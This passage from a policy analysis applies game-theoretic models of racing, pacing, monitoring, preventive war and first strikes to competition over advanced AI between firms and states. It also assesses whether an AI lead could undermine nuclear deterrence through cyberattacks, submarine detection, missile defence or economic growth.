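If news of the other firm's actions takes four years to arrive, waiting for proof that it has stopped is so dangerous that a firm does better to stop on the agreed date and hope the other does too. With a one-year delay, waiting is safe enough to be tempting. Each firm knows that the other is tempted too, so the agreement collapses, but a year is still too long for either to risk stopping first. Stopping first becomes worthwhile only when the delay falls below about seven months. Even with nearly instant news, two willing firms at this level of trust still have up to a 30% chance of racing to disaster.

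The exact percentages are not grounds for reassurance or alarm, because cooperation can survive on 8% trust here only when a safe stop is valued at more than eight times a race. More generally, a modest improvement in monitoring can undermine an agreement that depended on neither side being able to check on the other. A government that plans to rely on better monitoring may have to improve it a great deal before it helps.

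### Keeping pace with safety

Several heads of AI companies have called for slowing development to a pace that safety work can match, rather than stopping it. *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, also by Fudenberg and Koh, models this choice. Two firms can each develop at any speed from zero to a maximum, and can change speed at any time. The safety threshold is the highest capability that current safety research and institutions can handle, and it rises at a fixed speed below the firms' maximum. There is no danger while both firms are at or below the threshold. When the more capable firm is above it, both face a hazard, which may grow as that firm gets further above the threshold.

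A firm races if it develops at full speed forever, and paces if it stays level with the threshold as the threshold moves. Suppose that developing at full speed raises a firm's own profit at a rate of 40% a year and reduces its rival's at a rate of 20% a year. Suppose also that the threshold moves at half of full speed, and that the hazard is the same at any distance above the threshold.

The firms' profits grow at 20% a year if both race and 10% a year if both pace. If the hazard is less than the difference, 10% a year, each firm prefers both racing to both pacing, so pacing cannot last.

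A firm slightly ahead of a rival that always races can keep both firms safe by slowing to the speed of the threshold until the rival catches up. This halves the firm's own contribution to its growth, which lowers its annual growth by 20 percentage points, and doesn't change the rival's progress. Slowing down is therefore worthwhile if the hazard is above 20%, and always racing is then no longer an equilibrium. If the hazard is between 10% and 20%, racing and pacing are both equilibria, as in the coordination game, and the firms would be better off pacing.

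Faster safety research helps by reducing what firms give up when they pace. If the threshold moved at three-quarters of full speed, the boundaries would fall from 10% and 20% to 5% and 10%, and a hazard of 15% would rule out permanent racing. But if the hazard starts at zero and grows steadily with distance, racing can remain an equilibrium even when safety advances almost as fast as capability.

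Pacing also has to begin in time, because in this model capability above the threshold stays dangerous during a pause until safety research catches up. With a hazard of 15% and a discount rate of 30%, two evenly matched firms would wait if catching up took less than about a year, but would give up on safety and race if it took longer.

A firm may also have better models in its laboratory than it has shown the public. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* represents this as a fixed lag between developing a model and deploying it, during which the rival cannot see the model. A firm that breaks an agreement to pace can then build a lead before its rival finds out and starts racing. With a three-year lag and the threshold moving at half speed, the lead would equal a year and a half of full-speed work.

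Pacing fails with any lag when the hazard is low, and can survive any lag when the hazard is high. Between these extremes, the longest tolerable lag depends on the hazard. With the same growth and discount rates, it is about three years at a hazard of 15% but only about one year at 12%. The growth rates are invented, so these figures show only that each side has to learn sooner what the other has built when the danger is milder. One way to shorten the lag is to let an outside evaluator, such as the research organisation METR, work inside the companies and report on progress before deployment.

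Both models assume that moving ahead of a rival always raises profit. Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026), in *AI Safety and Competition*, find that firms may also delay deploying a system to learn from a rival's experiments, and that competition can cause too much delay as well as too much haste. Haste is more likely when the firms' technologies are closely related.

### What changes for states

Fudenberg and Koh model firms, though they suggest in both papers that their results might apply to the United States and China. In these models, a disaster matters to a firm only because it ends the firm's profits. A government that also cared about the deaths of its citizens would find pacing easier to sustain.

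But a government may also care much more than a firm about coming second. If shares in the earlier example depended on the squares of (1 + own) and (1 + rival), a small lead would count for more. The upper bound on the race would then move from year 9 to year 19, and the cumulative risk by the upper bound would rise from 36% to 61%. A state that expects a winning rival to dominate it forever would have reason to race for even longer.

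Pacing also requires the leader to let its rival catch up. When one firm is ahead, it eventually slows down while the follower catches up at full speed, and then both pace. Roussel and colleagues call this situation "Subversion" when it occurs between states. A leading state might refuse to slow down, because military parity is harder for a government to accept than an even market is for a firm.

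Monitoring also carries risks for the state being watched. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, argue that an agreement needs enough monitoring to expose cheating but not so much that it helps the other side attack. Sometimes no level of monitoring meets both conditions. After the Gulf War, Iraq obstructed the most intrusive weapons inspections although it had nothing to hide, because it believed the United States would use the findings to help overthrow Saddam Hussein. Between the world wars, the most successful limits covered only large warships, which rivals could count through espionage without sending inspectors.

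Computing power for AI is easier to hide than a warship but harder to hide than a secret laboratory. Large data centres need conspicuous cooling equipment, but according to *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), the research group Epoch AI had located facilities holding only 15% of the world's 20.2 million advanced AI chips. Epoch relied on public sources and looked for large, visible sites, so a government with spies could presumably find more. It would still struggle to find underwater or otherwise well-hidden sites, or to detect training spread over many small clusters, as *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) notes. A state that had stopped would therefore find it hard to prove that it was not continuing elsewhere.

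*Better Monitoring and Better Spying* (2021) warns that more capable monitoring technology can also make espionage more effective, so it does not remove the problem. Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, applies this to an imagined agreement under which the United States and China would declare their largest training runs. Inspectors might need data on chips, network traffic and the training itself to check that a run stayed within its limit. The same data could show how fast a country can mobilise its computing power and which sites do national-security work. Better software for analysing the data would catch more cheating but also reveal more secrets, so the inspected country might share less.

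The timing of detection matters more than in Fudenberg and Koh's models, where the rival can still respond after a late discovery. Daley points out that if inspectors detect a forbidden training run only after the developer has trained and copied the model, it is too late for a warning. He thinks an agreement to give warning is most plausible when neither country can be sure that a temporary lead would last. A leader that expects a lasting monopoly would have no reason to join.

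## Models of early attack and early use

In the models of racing and pausing, the worst one side can do to the other is get ahead of it. But a government might also attack, either by bombing a rival's data centres before they produce anything decisive or by using its own new system while the system still works. The theory of why a government might do either is older than the AI race, and much of it comes from the more general question of why states go to war.

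### Why rational states fight

In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, Fearon (1995) asks why states fight when war is destructive. Two states that could foresee the result of a war would do better to agree on a similar outcome and avoid the destruction. Suppose one state has a 70% chance of winning a war over a disputed province, and each side would lose the equivalent of 10% of the province's value by fighting. The stronger state's expected gain from war is then 60% of the province's value, and the weaker state's is 20%. Both would therefore do better with any division that gives the stronger state between 60% and 80% of the province.

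Fearon finds two convincing reasons why rational states might miss such a bargain. The first is that each side knows things about its own strength that the other does not, and has reasons to bluff. Before their war of 1904, Japan knew far more than Russia about the quality of the Japanese army, and Japanese spies had found Russia's weak points. Russian leaders refused concessions because they thought they were much stronger. Japan could not easily correct them, because they had no reason to believe mere claims, and explaining how Japan planned to win would have helped Russia prepare. A government whose AI can break into enemy networks is in a similar position, since the most convincing proof would show the enemy which vulnerability to fix.

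The second reason is the commitment problem, which can cause a war even if neither side is uncertain about the other. *War as a Commitment Problem* (Powell, 2006) uses the approach of the Second World War to show that a lack of information is not always the obstacle to peace. Britain spent much of the 1930s unsure of what Hitler wanted, and offered him larger and larger concessions to find out. War came as Britain grew more certain of his aims. A few days before it began, the foreign secretary, Lord Halifax, wrote that if Hitler really wanted to annex land in the East, he saw no way of accommodating him. Better intelligence about a rival helps to keep the peace only if the government can accept what the rival turns out to want.

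### When no concession is enough

A state that is strong today may expect to be much weaker next year, either because it is a laggard and the holder is nearing a breakthrough, or because it is a holder about to lose its monopoly. Its rising rival does not want a war while it is still weak, so it offers to concede everything for now. Powell shows when even that offer fails to prevent war.

Suppose the two states are contesting a prize that yields the same benefit every year, and that holding it forever is worth 1. The discount factor, d, is how much a benefit next year is worth relative to the same benefit this year. If d is 0.9, this year's benefit is worth 0.1 and the benefits of all later years together are worth 0.9.

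If the declining state attacks now, it wins the whole prize with probability p. The war costs it the equivalent of k years of the prize, and each year is worth 1 − d. Attacking is therefore worth:

p − (1 − d)k

If it accepts peace, the most it can get this year is everything, which is worth 1 − d. From next year the rising state would win a war with probability q, at a cost of m years of the prize. It can always fight, so it will not settle for less than q − (1 − d)m, whatever it promised earlier. That leaves the declining state at most 1 − q + (1 − d)m from next year on, and it discounts this by d. It attacks, even though its rival has offered it everything today, if:

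p − (1 − d)k > (1 − d) + d(1 − q) + d(1 − d)m

Let the declining state's chance of winning now be 0.7, the discount factor 0.9 and the rising state's war cost one year of the prize:

| Rising state's chance of winning later (q) | Declining state's war cost (k) | Attack now | Best credible peace | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 1 year | 0.60 | 0.28 | Attack |
| 0.5 | 1 year | 0.60 | 0.64 | Peace possible |
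| 0.9 | 5 years | 0.20 | 0.28 | Peace possible |

With a war cost of one year, the declining state switches to attacking when the rising state's later chance of winning passes about 0.54. This test favours peace because it assumes that the rising state will later take only the minimum it could get by fighting. In Fearon's version, the rising state takes as much as it can without provoking a war. Peace in the second row is then worth only 0.46 to the declining state, so it attacks there too.

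Fearon stresses that the declining state in these models fears the peace it will have to accept, not necessarily a later attack. In 1914 German leaders worried about the growth of Russian military power, partly because a stronger Russia could push harder in the Balkans and endanger Germany's ally, Austria-Hungary. Russia might have liked to promise restraint, but once it was stronger, it would have been tempted to press its advantage because Austria-Hungary would have had to give way. Fearon does not think this logic alone produced the war, since German leaders seem to have hoped at first that Russia would back down, but it made them more willing to risk war.

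The speed of the change matters as much as its size. In the first row of the table, the declining state's chance of winning falls from 70% to 10% in a single year. If the same fall were spread evenly over seven years, the rising state could let the declining state have the whole prize during that time. That would be worth 0.62 to the declining state, slightly more than the 0.60 it expects from war. If the fall took six years, the offer would be worth only 0.57, and the declining state would attack. AI could therefore raise the risk of war if it compresses decades of change into a few years.

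A more patient state has a stronger incentive to attack. In the first row, the declining state would accept losing up to 4.2 years of the prize in a war. If the discount factor were 0.99 rather than 0.9, it would accept losing up to 58 years, because it would be weighing a temporary loss against a permanent one. On these terms, a government that expects a rival's advantage to last forever and cares about its country's distant future could justify an extremely destructive war.

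That conclusion depends on the damage being temporary. Powell also considers a war that destroys a fixed share of the prize for good. If both states are very patient, the declining one attacks when

fall in its chance of winning × share of the prize that survives > share destroyed

If war would destroy 20% of the prize, attacking is worthwhile only if the fall would exceed 25 percentage points. If war would destroy half, the fall would have to exceed 100 points, which is impossible. A government that expects a nuclear war to ruin half of what it is fighting for should therefore prefer even a very lopsided peace, unless it thinks subjection to the rival is worse than having nothing.

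Both versions also assume that a war settles the contest, but an attack on data centres might only delay the rival. In the first row, a strike certain to postpone the power shift by two years would be worth at most about 1.4 years of the prize. That is a third of the loss the state would accept to fight a war that might end the contest. The state would also face the same decision again two years later.

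### Concessions that shift the balance

Fearon notes that a rising state can sometimes avoid the problem by limiting its own growth or handing over part of what makes it strong. Partly for this reason, classical European diplomacy expected states that gained territory to let others make compensating gains. A holder could in principle similarly share chips or models with the state that fears it.

A concession that adds to the other side's power can create a new commitment problem. In 1939 Stalin demanded tiny islands in the Gulf of Finland, apparently to protect Leningrad. The Finns were reluctant to give them up, partly because they feared he would use them to extract more. The dispute led to a war that both sides would have preferred to avoid.

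An earlier model by Fearon, which Powell reworks, suggests that size matters here too, because states can keep bargaining without a war if each concession changes the balance only slightly. War becomes a danger when a single concession makes the balance jump, as control of a mountain pass might. In Powell's version, if war destroys 20% of the prize, only a jump of at least 25 percentage points is sure to cause a war. A holder could deliver computer chips in instalments and stop if the recipient misused them, but the weights of a decisive AI model would pass to the recipient all at once.

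Powell describes another route to war that requires no shift in power. Two states may deter each other indefinitely, but only by spending heavily every year. If deterrence takes 15% of their combined resources each year, while a war would permanently destroy 10% and leave the winner with nobody to deter, at least one of them prefers to fight, provided they are patient enough. President Eisenhower worried in 1953 that the endless cost of staying ahead of the Soviet Union might drive the United States to war or dictatorship. An endless AI race could create the same pressure, but only if war seemed likely to consume far fewer resources than continuing the race.

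### Striking first out of fear

Sometimes the shift in power would come within hours, because the side that strikes first gains a large advantage. Fearon compares this to two gunslingers. Each would most like to shoot the other in the back, but would rather live in peace than fight a duel. They can agree to leave each other alone, but neither can trust the other to keep the agreement.

Two states have no stable peaceful division of the prize if the advantage of striking first exceeds their combined losses from war. Suppose state A wins with probability 0.7 if it strikes first and 0.3 if the other does. If war inflicts losses on each side worth 25% of the prize, any division that gives A between 45% and 55% will hold. If those losses are only 15% each, A will attack unless it has at least 55%, and the other state will attack if A has more than 45%, so no division will hold.

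Powell shows that a first-strike advantage creates the preventive-war problem on a shorter timescale. As Leventoğlu and Slantchev (2007) explain, a state can strike first or let the advantage pass to its opponent. Waiting is therefore like accepting a sudden loss of power.

Fearon doubts that the extreme case has ever occurred. Even in July 1914, when European leaders overestimated the value of attacking, he finds none who reasoned that war was inevitable because somebody would always want to go first, and they had been living in peace with the same weapons. He thinks a first-strike advantage usually does harm by narrowing the range of workable bargains, which makes a bluff or a misjudgement more likely to end in war. The 1914 comparison is less reassuring for a new AI capability, since the two sides would have no record of living in peace with it.

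He also points out that a technology can favour attack without giving an advantage to whoever goes first. It may make total victory and total defeat more likely, and stalemate less likely. States that care most about survival might then be more reluctant to fight.

Fear of being attacked can lead one side to attack even if neither wants to. The economist Thomas Schelling, in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), called this the reciprocal fear of surprise attack. He imagined a householder who goes downstairs with a gun and meets an armed burglar. Both would be happy for the burglar to leave, but each may shoot because he thinks the other is about to, or because he thinks the other expects him to.

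A simple example shows how fear of an attack could make one more likely. Suppose a government believes there is a 10% chance that its rival's leaders would strike whatever happened, and a further 15% chance that they would strike only if they thought they faced at least a 10% risk of being struck themselves. If the rival's leaders believe the same about the government, the risk is really 25%. If there is another 20% chance that they would strike at a risk of 25%, the total rises to 45%, mostly from leaders who would strike only because they feared an attack.

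Fearon is sceptical because this is a coordination game, and he finds it far-fetched that two governments could not resolve it by talking. He also cites an argument by Powell that rational adversaries do not fall into Schelling's spiral. Talking may help less if the attack each side fears would take minutes and involve no visible preparations. Rendall and colleagues note that a state might enter a confrontation without knowing that hackers had already compromised its systems. They add that even unjustified worries about a disarming first strike could make states quick to attack.

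### Attacking on suspicion

The declining state in Powell's model knows that the shift in power is coming. With AI, it may not know whether its rival is trying to develop the technology. Alexandre Debs and Nuno Monteiro (2014), in *Known Unknowns*, argue that this uncertainty makes preventive war possible in many cases. Most large and rapid shifts in power come from a decision to invest in weapons, not from economic growth that nobody controls. A rival will not start a weapons programme that it cannot hide and expects to provoke an attack. But if it can hide the programme, it may hope to finish before anyone notices. Its opponent knows this, and may attack without proof that a programme exists.

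In a simplified version of their argument, the rival loses 10 by running a secret programme, gains 60 if the programme succeeds, and loses 40 if it is attacked. The other state loses 100 if the rival arms, and 10 if it launches an attack that is sure to prevent this. It attacks if it finds evidence of a programme, but otherwise has to guess whether one exists.

Neither side can be predictable. If the state never attacked without evidence, the rival would have a good reason to start a programme. If the rival always had a programme, the state would always attack. In equilibrium, the rival runs a programme just often enough that a state which has found nothing still sees a 10% chance of one. At that point the expected harm from waiting, 10% of 100, equals the cost of an attack. The state attacks just often enough to make the rival indifferent too:

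| Chance of detecting a programme | Chance of attack when there is no evidence |
|---|---|
| 20% | 75% |
| 40% | 50% |
| Above 50% | None |

Of the attacks made without evidence, 90% hit a rival that had no programme. If the state lost 5 instead of 10 by attacking, the proportion would rise to 95%, because the state would act on weaker suspicions. Debs and Monteiro also conclude, more generally, that the more effective preventive war is, the more likely it is to be fought against a state that is not arming. Their main historical example is the US invasion of Iraq in 2003.

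AI fits the model well in one respect. Military and commercial training runs are hard to tell apart, so a rival can hope to present its new capability as an accomplished fact. But the model also applies only if an attack would work with tolerable losses. Between two nuclear powers, attacking on suspicion may do a state far more harm than it expects from waiting. In that case it does not attack, even if its intelligence about the rival is poor.

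### A capability that may expire

A power that does not want to destroy its rival's programme must still decide when to use its own technology. In *Timing of Cyber Conflict* (2014), Robert Axelrod and Rumen Iliev model this choice for tools that exploit flaws in an enemy's software. Such a tool may stop working because the enemy notices it being used, or because the enemy happens to fix the flaw first.

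Three quantities matter. The stakes are what the holder would gain by using the tool now. Stealth is the chance that the tool will still work next year if the holder uses it, and persistence is the chance that it will still work if the holder does not. Using it brings the stakes now plus whatever chance remains of using it again. Waiting brings only the chance of using it later. The holder should therefore use it when:

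stakes > discount factor × (persistence − stealth) × value of having the tool

The value of having the tool depends in turn on how the holder plans to use it:

value = average gain per year ÷ (1 − discount factor × average chance that the tool survives the year)

Suppose the roll of a die sets each year's stakes, from 1 to 6. The discount factor is 0.9 and stealth is 0.1, so a tool rarely survives being used. The table gives the value of the tool for each possible rule:

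| Lowest roll at which the holder uses the tool | Value at persistence 0.9 | Value at persistence 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.85 | 3.85 |
| 2 | 4.22 | 3.79 |
| 3 | 4.48 | 3.53 |
| 4 | 4.55 | 3.05 |
| 5 | 4.26 | 2.32 |
| 6 | 3.23 | 1.32 |

At persistence 0.9, the threshold is 0.9 × 0.8 × 4.55, or about 3.3, so the best rule is to wait for a stake of 4 or more. At persistence 0.3, the threshold is only about 0.7, so the holder uses the tool at any stake, because it will probably be useless by next year.

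A rival that is catching up can lower persistence in this way. Its own AI may find and repair the flaws that the holder's system exploits, without anyone in the rival's government knowing that the holder had found them. In this example, once persistence falls below about 0.39, the holder stops being selective and uses its system at the first opportunity. Greater stealth also makes the holder less selective, because it is more likely to keep the system after using it. If stealth were 0.8 and persistence 0.9, the holder would act on a roll of 2 or more.

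But a rare emergency can make waiting worthwhile. If the 6 on the die becomes a 60, which might represent a war for national survival, then at persistence 0.9 the holder saves its system for that emergency alone. Even at 0.3, it doesn't use the system on the two lowest rolls. Holding the system in reserve therefore has value as insurance, and that value is probably large for a capability that could decide a war.

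The stakes in the model are the net gains from using the system. Crashing an enemy's computers in secret may be worth something on any day of the year. If using the system openly would start a nuclear war, the net gain may always be negative, and the holder should let the system expire unused. The pressure to use a capability early is therefore greatest for limited, deniable operations, and a holder might use up its advantage on these before a crisis in which the system could have been decisive. Axelrod and Iliev's model also leaves out the rival's decisions. A rival that expected the holder to strike before its system expired might strike first, or hurry to repair its networks, which would bring the expiry date forward.

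### How likely is a preventive attack over AI?

*The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Burdette and Demelash, 2025), by two RAND Corporation researchers, is the fullest application of these ideas to AI. It sets out the variables that create pressure for a preventive attack and uses them to assess three scenarios. Burdette and Demelash conclude that the probability of war is low in absolute terms, and that a state is more likely to attack to preserve its own monopoly on AGI than to prevent a rival from gaining one.

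Clark (2025), in *Import AI 430*, lists their four variables:

- the characteristics of the expected shift in power
- how effective the different ways of preventing it would be
- what those ways would cost
- how inevitable a conflict with the rival seems, which includes the prospect of excessive demands once the rival is stronger

The first three correspond roughly to quantities in Fearon's and Powell's models. The fourth covers the models' assumption that a stronger rival will use its strength.

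The four conditions make an attack likely only in combination. A leader who expects AGI to transform the balance of power has no reason to bomb data centres if the rival can quickly rebuild them, or if the rival's new strength seems unthreatening. Even an effective strike that requires few sacrifices has little appeal if AI spreads so slowly through the economy and the armed forces that a laggard has time to catch up. If each condition had a 50% chance of holding, independently of the others, all four would hold only one time in sixteen. They are probably not independent, however, because a leader convinced that AGI will be decisive is also likely to fear what the rival would do with it and to accept greater sacrifices to stop it.

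In *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?*, Delaney applies Fearon's two mechanisms to superintelligence and is more worried. Delaney thinks a country that develops it alone is more than 50% likely to gain a decisive strategic advantage, and that other states might rationally go to war to prevent this. A reader who had also studied the question put the chance of such an advantage below 10%, because reliably defeating a nuclear deterrent is so hard. The two agree about the commitment problem but disagree about how much power would shift.

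Rendall and colleagues give several reasons to expect restraint. Superintelligence is still theoretical, so policymakers may dismiss it as science fiction. Cyberattacks might fail to stop a rival's programme, and the two leading countries in AI both have nuclear weapons. Citing Burdette and Demelash among others, they find it hard to imagine either country going to war to stop a nuclear-armed rival from doing something that looks harmless. But they note that the United States risked nuclear war in the Cuban missile crisis, and they think a government might do so again if it could see a rival's AI rapidly improving itself.

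The commitment model helps explain why a monopolist might be more likely to attack than a laggard. In one example, a laggard's chance of winning a war is about to fall from 50% to 10%, and a monopolist's from 90% to 50%. With a discount factor of 0.9 and war losses to the rising state worth one year of the prize, the laggard would accept losses of its own worth up to 2.2 years of the prize, and the monopolist up to 2.6. The difference is small, but the monopolist should also lose less in a war, because it can use its AI to blunt the enemy's response. It has also seen its own system work, whereas the laggard has to act on a forecast.

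Burdette and Demelash find that an attack is most likely if leaders expect AGI to bring explosive growth and decisive military advantages, especially if they also expect rapid change and a lasting first-mover advantage. Clark infers that telling leaders how powerful AI might become could make them more likely to attack, although keeping them ignorant seems indefensible. RAND proposes making AI infrastructure harder to destroy, for instance by dispersing and hardening data centres, which would lower the expected benefit of a strike whatever leaders believed about AGI.

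The low estimate of the risk therefore rests partly on leaders' doubts about AGI, which could disappear quickly after a public demonstration. The danger of fighting a nuclear power is a more durable restraint. That restraint would weaken only if AI gave one side a credible way to find the other's submarines, stop its missiles or cut its leaders off from their forces.

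## Military assessments of whether an AI lead would be decisive

A state has a second-strike capability if it can still retaliate with nuclear weapons after a nuclear attack. Fearon, in a chapter for the collection by Kreps and colleagues, uses North Korea to show how much protection this gives. North Korea has 7% as many people as the United States and a tiny economy. Before nuclear weapons, such a country could not have held off a determined great power without a strong ally. Today an invader would risk losing some of its own cities. Fearon compares older conflicts to wrestling matches, in which size and strength decide, and conflicts between nuclear powers to auctions, in which each side bids by accepting a higher risk of nuclear war. The weaker side can win if it cares more about the outcome.

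An AI lead would therefore be decisive against a nuclear power only if it removed that power's ability to retaliate. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes Aschenbrenner's prediction that such a lead "would be decisive even against nuclear deterrents".

Pimpale (2026) argues in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* that a disarming strike is physically possible but has been too expensive, and that AI could lower the cost. In a single strike, the attacker would have to stop the rival from launching while the attacker's warheads are in flight, destroy the rival's submarines, mobile launchers and underground silos, and shoot down any missiles that survive. The attacker's leaders would also have to be willing to use nuclear weapons first. More accurate missiles could destroy silos with smaller warheads, which might reduce deaths from millions to tens of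 thousands and make leaders less reluctant to strike.

### A disarming cyberattack

A cyberattack on the rival's command system could block retaliation without finding any weapons. The holder's AI would have to enter the networks that carry orders to the rival's nuclear forces, stay hidden, and cut off all those forces at the same moment. Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani, scholars at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, told Rodriguez (2026), in *Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani on how AI won't end nuclear deterrence*, that they doubt AI will end deterrence but think cyberattack may be the most plausible way to block retaliation. Even a bunker 700 metres underground, which can protect a country's leaders, would not protect the networks that connect them to their weapons.

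Fearon points out that the effect of a cyberattack would probably be temporary, so the attacker would still have to destroy the weapons or overthrow the government. The defender can also physically separate ("air-gap") its command system from outside networks and encrypt radio orders with printed tables of random codes. It can also prepare to launch if headquarters falls silent. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* reports that, by most accounts, the Soviet Perimeter system would have passed launch authority to local commanders if it detected an attack and the General Staff did not respond. Such a system makes a cyberattack less useful, but it also increases the danger of a false alarm.

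Weisiger (2025), in *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence*, notes that cyberattacks have never disabled a whole society, even in Ukraine, where Russia has a strong motive to try. That record is weak evidence of what much more capable AI could do. Pimpale cites the skill of Anthropic's Mythos model at finding software flaws, but still considers it unlikely that an attacker could hack early-warning systems outright. Confusing or delaying them would be a more realistic aim, though the attacker could not rehearse either kind of attack on the real target.

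Fearon imagines a series of threats and replies that leads to an AI able to brainwash or blackmail the people inside an air-gapped system. He has no answer to that threat, but he suspects that if such an AI existed, nuclear weapons would not be among the world's five biggest problems.

### Finding submarines and mobile missiles

To disarm a rival, a physical strike has to find all of its mobile nuclear forces. One submarine can carry as many as 200 warheads, so missing even one submarine could be ruinous. If a rival has ten submarines at sea and the attacker has a 95% chance of finding and sinking each, independently of the others, the attacker's chance of sinking all ten is about 60%. To have a 95% chance of sinking all ten, it would need about a 99.5% chance against each.

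Pimpale proposes combining several kinds of sensors to find submarines. In some conditions, radar satellites can spot the wake that a moving submarine leaves on the surface. Satellites with lasers could detect submarines within 200 metres of the surface in clear weather, and underwater drones could then follow them. But Winter-Levy notes that the search covers tens of millions of square miles of noisy water that radar can barely penetrate. Modern submarines are so quiet that they sometimes collide with each other. A defender can also jam the sensors or play recordings of submarines through underwater loudspeakers. Fearon relays a suggestion to base submarines in Lake Superior or Lake Baikal, where enemy submarine hunters could not follow.

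These obstacles might matter less if AI greatly accelerated science. An OpenAI paper, *AI and International Security* (Pruet, Makanju and colleagues, 2026), describes a scenario in which, by 2030, AI makes undersea sensing advance ten times as fast. The field would have gained a century of progress by 2040, before the last of twelve planned American Columbia-class submarines had entered service. The scenario is not a forecast, but it shows why a navy that plans submarines decades ahead might worry.

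Mobile launchers, which China and Russia use but the United States does not, look more vulnerable. American satellites and aircraft already collect more data than human analysts can examine, and an AI could be trained to recognise the vehicles from pictures of parades in Beijing. Crews can hide the launchers under netting, set up decoys, and drive short distances at night or under cloud. In a crisis, China or Russia could also attack the satellites.

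Winter-Levy points out that a rival would see the holder of an AI lead filling the oceans with sensors, and would have time to react. But the rival might never notice that the holder had found a much better way to analyse data it was already collecting.

### Missile defence

A missile defence might only have to intercept the warheads that survived a first strike. If the strike destroyed 95% of an arsenal of 600 warheads, 30 would survive, and the defence would have to stop nearly all of them the first time it was used in combat.

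Pimpale envisages tens of thousands of interceptors in orbit. They have been uneconomical because each costs more than the missile it stops, $10 million against $1 million in Pimpale's example. If AI cut the interceptor's cost to $100,000 while a rival without such AI still paid $1 million per missile, the defender could outbuild the attacker.

That example requires a hundredfold fall in cost. Pimpale suggests that AI could cut the cost of military hardware roughly tenfold by the mid-2030s, which would only make the interceptor as cheap as the missile. Even a tenfold cut would be hard to achieve. At the two rocket companies whose accounts Pimpale examines, producing and delivering their products accounts for 31% to 51% of spending. If research and administration became free, total costs would still be a third to a half of their current level. The rest of the saving would have to come from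 cheaper production and parts. Pimpale expects some parts to become much cheaper, since a device that measures which way a satellite is pointing can cost over $100,000 but contain only a few thousand dollars' worth of components.

Fearon argues that a rival would respond by making its weapons harder to intercept, using hypersonic missiles that can change course unpredictably and decoys that multiply the targets. Or it could avoid missiles by smuggling small bombs into the leading power's cities, as traffickers smuggle drugs, or by sending them into ports on underwater drones. Cheap interceptors would not stop either method. But an accident with a hidden bomb, or its discovery, could start a war.

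### New weapons

Jim Mitre and Joel Predd, RAND researchers whom Fearon quotes, warn of "the sudden emergence of decisive wonder weapons". For such a weapon to be decisive, one side would have to invent it, produce enough of it and train its forces to use it before the rival could adapt. Surprise would help, because nobody can prepare a specific defence against something they have not imagined. Rendall and colleagues suggest that people wondering whether a superintelligence could disarm a nuclear power might be like gorillas wondering how humans could defeat them.

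Fearon objects that if AI can do anything the laws of physics allow, no policy offers protection, and racing makes little sense because nobody could trust even their own government with such powers. He therefore looks for limits on what AI could do. For example, if a general chooses where to attack by tossing a coin in private, no AI can predict the choice before the order goes out.

Weisiger makes a similar point about military genius. Germany conquered France in 1940 through a brilliant deception, but if the French and British had understood the plan sooner, they could have cut off and encircled the German army. An AI might find the best available gamble, but it could still fail. New weapons also provoke new defences. In Ukraine, both sides have answered drones with jamming and netting. The most effective systems also become the most urgent targets, so an army that relied on AI would have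 to keep replacing the machines it lost.

Pruet and colleagues describe one way in which better planning could produce a sudden advantage. Suppose a tempting move leads to disaster eight decisions later. A planner that can look nine decisions ahead can use that move to trap an opponent that can look only seven ahead. A small improvement could therefore make a whole class of operations possible, though random choices and missing information would still limit how far ahead any planner could see.

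AI could still make a significant difference in ordinary warfare. Fearon accepts that it could help a state seize territory from a country without nuclear weapons, or make it easier for China to disable American forces at the start of an attack on Taiwan. He guesses that it would help defenders more overall, because attackers have to cross open ground. Even a large advantage of this kind would fall well short of letting one state dominate all the others.

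### Outgrowing everyone else

The holder of an AI lead might not need a particular weapon to dominate if AI made its economy grow far faster than any other. Rendall and colleagues quote a prediction by William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse that continued scaling of AI could bring a century's worth of technological progress in a decade. The holder would still have to turn its wealth into power over rivals that could destroy its cities. Winter-Levy notes that the American economy is already about 15 times the size of Russia's, yet the United States has limited leverage over Russia on matters Russia cares about enough.

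Growth would matter more for what it could buy. A much richer holder of the lead could afford all the satellites, drones and interceptors in Pimpale's plan at once, while its rival struggled to pay for countermeasures. The economic route to a decisive advantage is therefore most dangerous when combined with the others, though it might be enough by itself against states without nuclear weapons.

The sceptics also doubt that armies and industries can absorb AI quickly. Richard Danzig, a former US navy secretary, told Pruet and colleagues that the technology is like a feast set before someone whose jaw is wired shut. A drone swarm design has to be funded and manufactured, and troops trained to use it, before it can win a battle, and AI cannot simply make people agree on each step. Military victory may not bring political control either. The United States had far better technology than its opponents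 in Vietnam and Afghanistan but failed to impose its preferred government in either country. It also did not use its brief monopoly on atomic weapons in the 1940s to disarm the Soviet Union.

### How long a lead lasts

On an index compiled by Epoch AI, the best Chinese models have trailed the best American ones by seven months on average since 2023, with the gap ranging from four to 14 months. Estimates published in 2026 mostly fall within that range but disagree about the trend:

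- In the spring, a US government agency judged DeepSeek V4 Pro, then China's strongest model by its account, to be about eight months behind. It thought the gap was widening, but The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* notes that an independent index showed it holding steady.
- In July, the UK's AI Security Institute put leading Chinese open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, four to seven months behind. NDTV's *Chinese AI Is Catching Up To The US Faster Than Before* gives the institute's estimate for most of 2025 as six to ten months.
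- In late November, Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* put the possible gap at up to nine months. Chinese companies were finding it harder to rent advanced chips abroad and to train their models on the outputs of American ones, a practice called distillation.

The gap is small on some tests, but a few points can take months to gain. Stanford University's AI Index put the best American model only 2.7% ahead in March, according to Business Today (2026), and Mint's *DeepSeek narrows AI gap with US rivals to just 3%* reports a similar figure for one benchmark in the autumn. The size of the gap also depends on the test. *How far behind are open models?* finds that open models lag by about four to six months on public tests and eight to ten on private ones. None of these comparisons covers unreleased models.

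A seven-month lead is too short for most of the routes to dominance. The United States does not plan to launch the first satellite of its new radar network until 2028, so a rival seven months behind in AI could begin countermeasures long before the network was complete. Cyberattacks and better analysis of existing intelligence are the main exceptions, because they need little new hardware.

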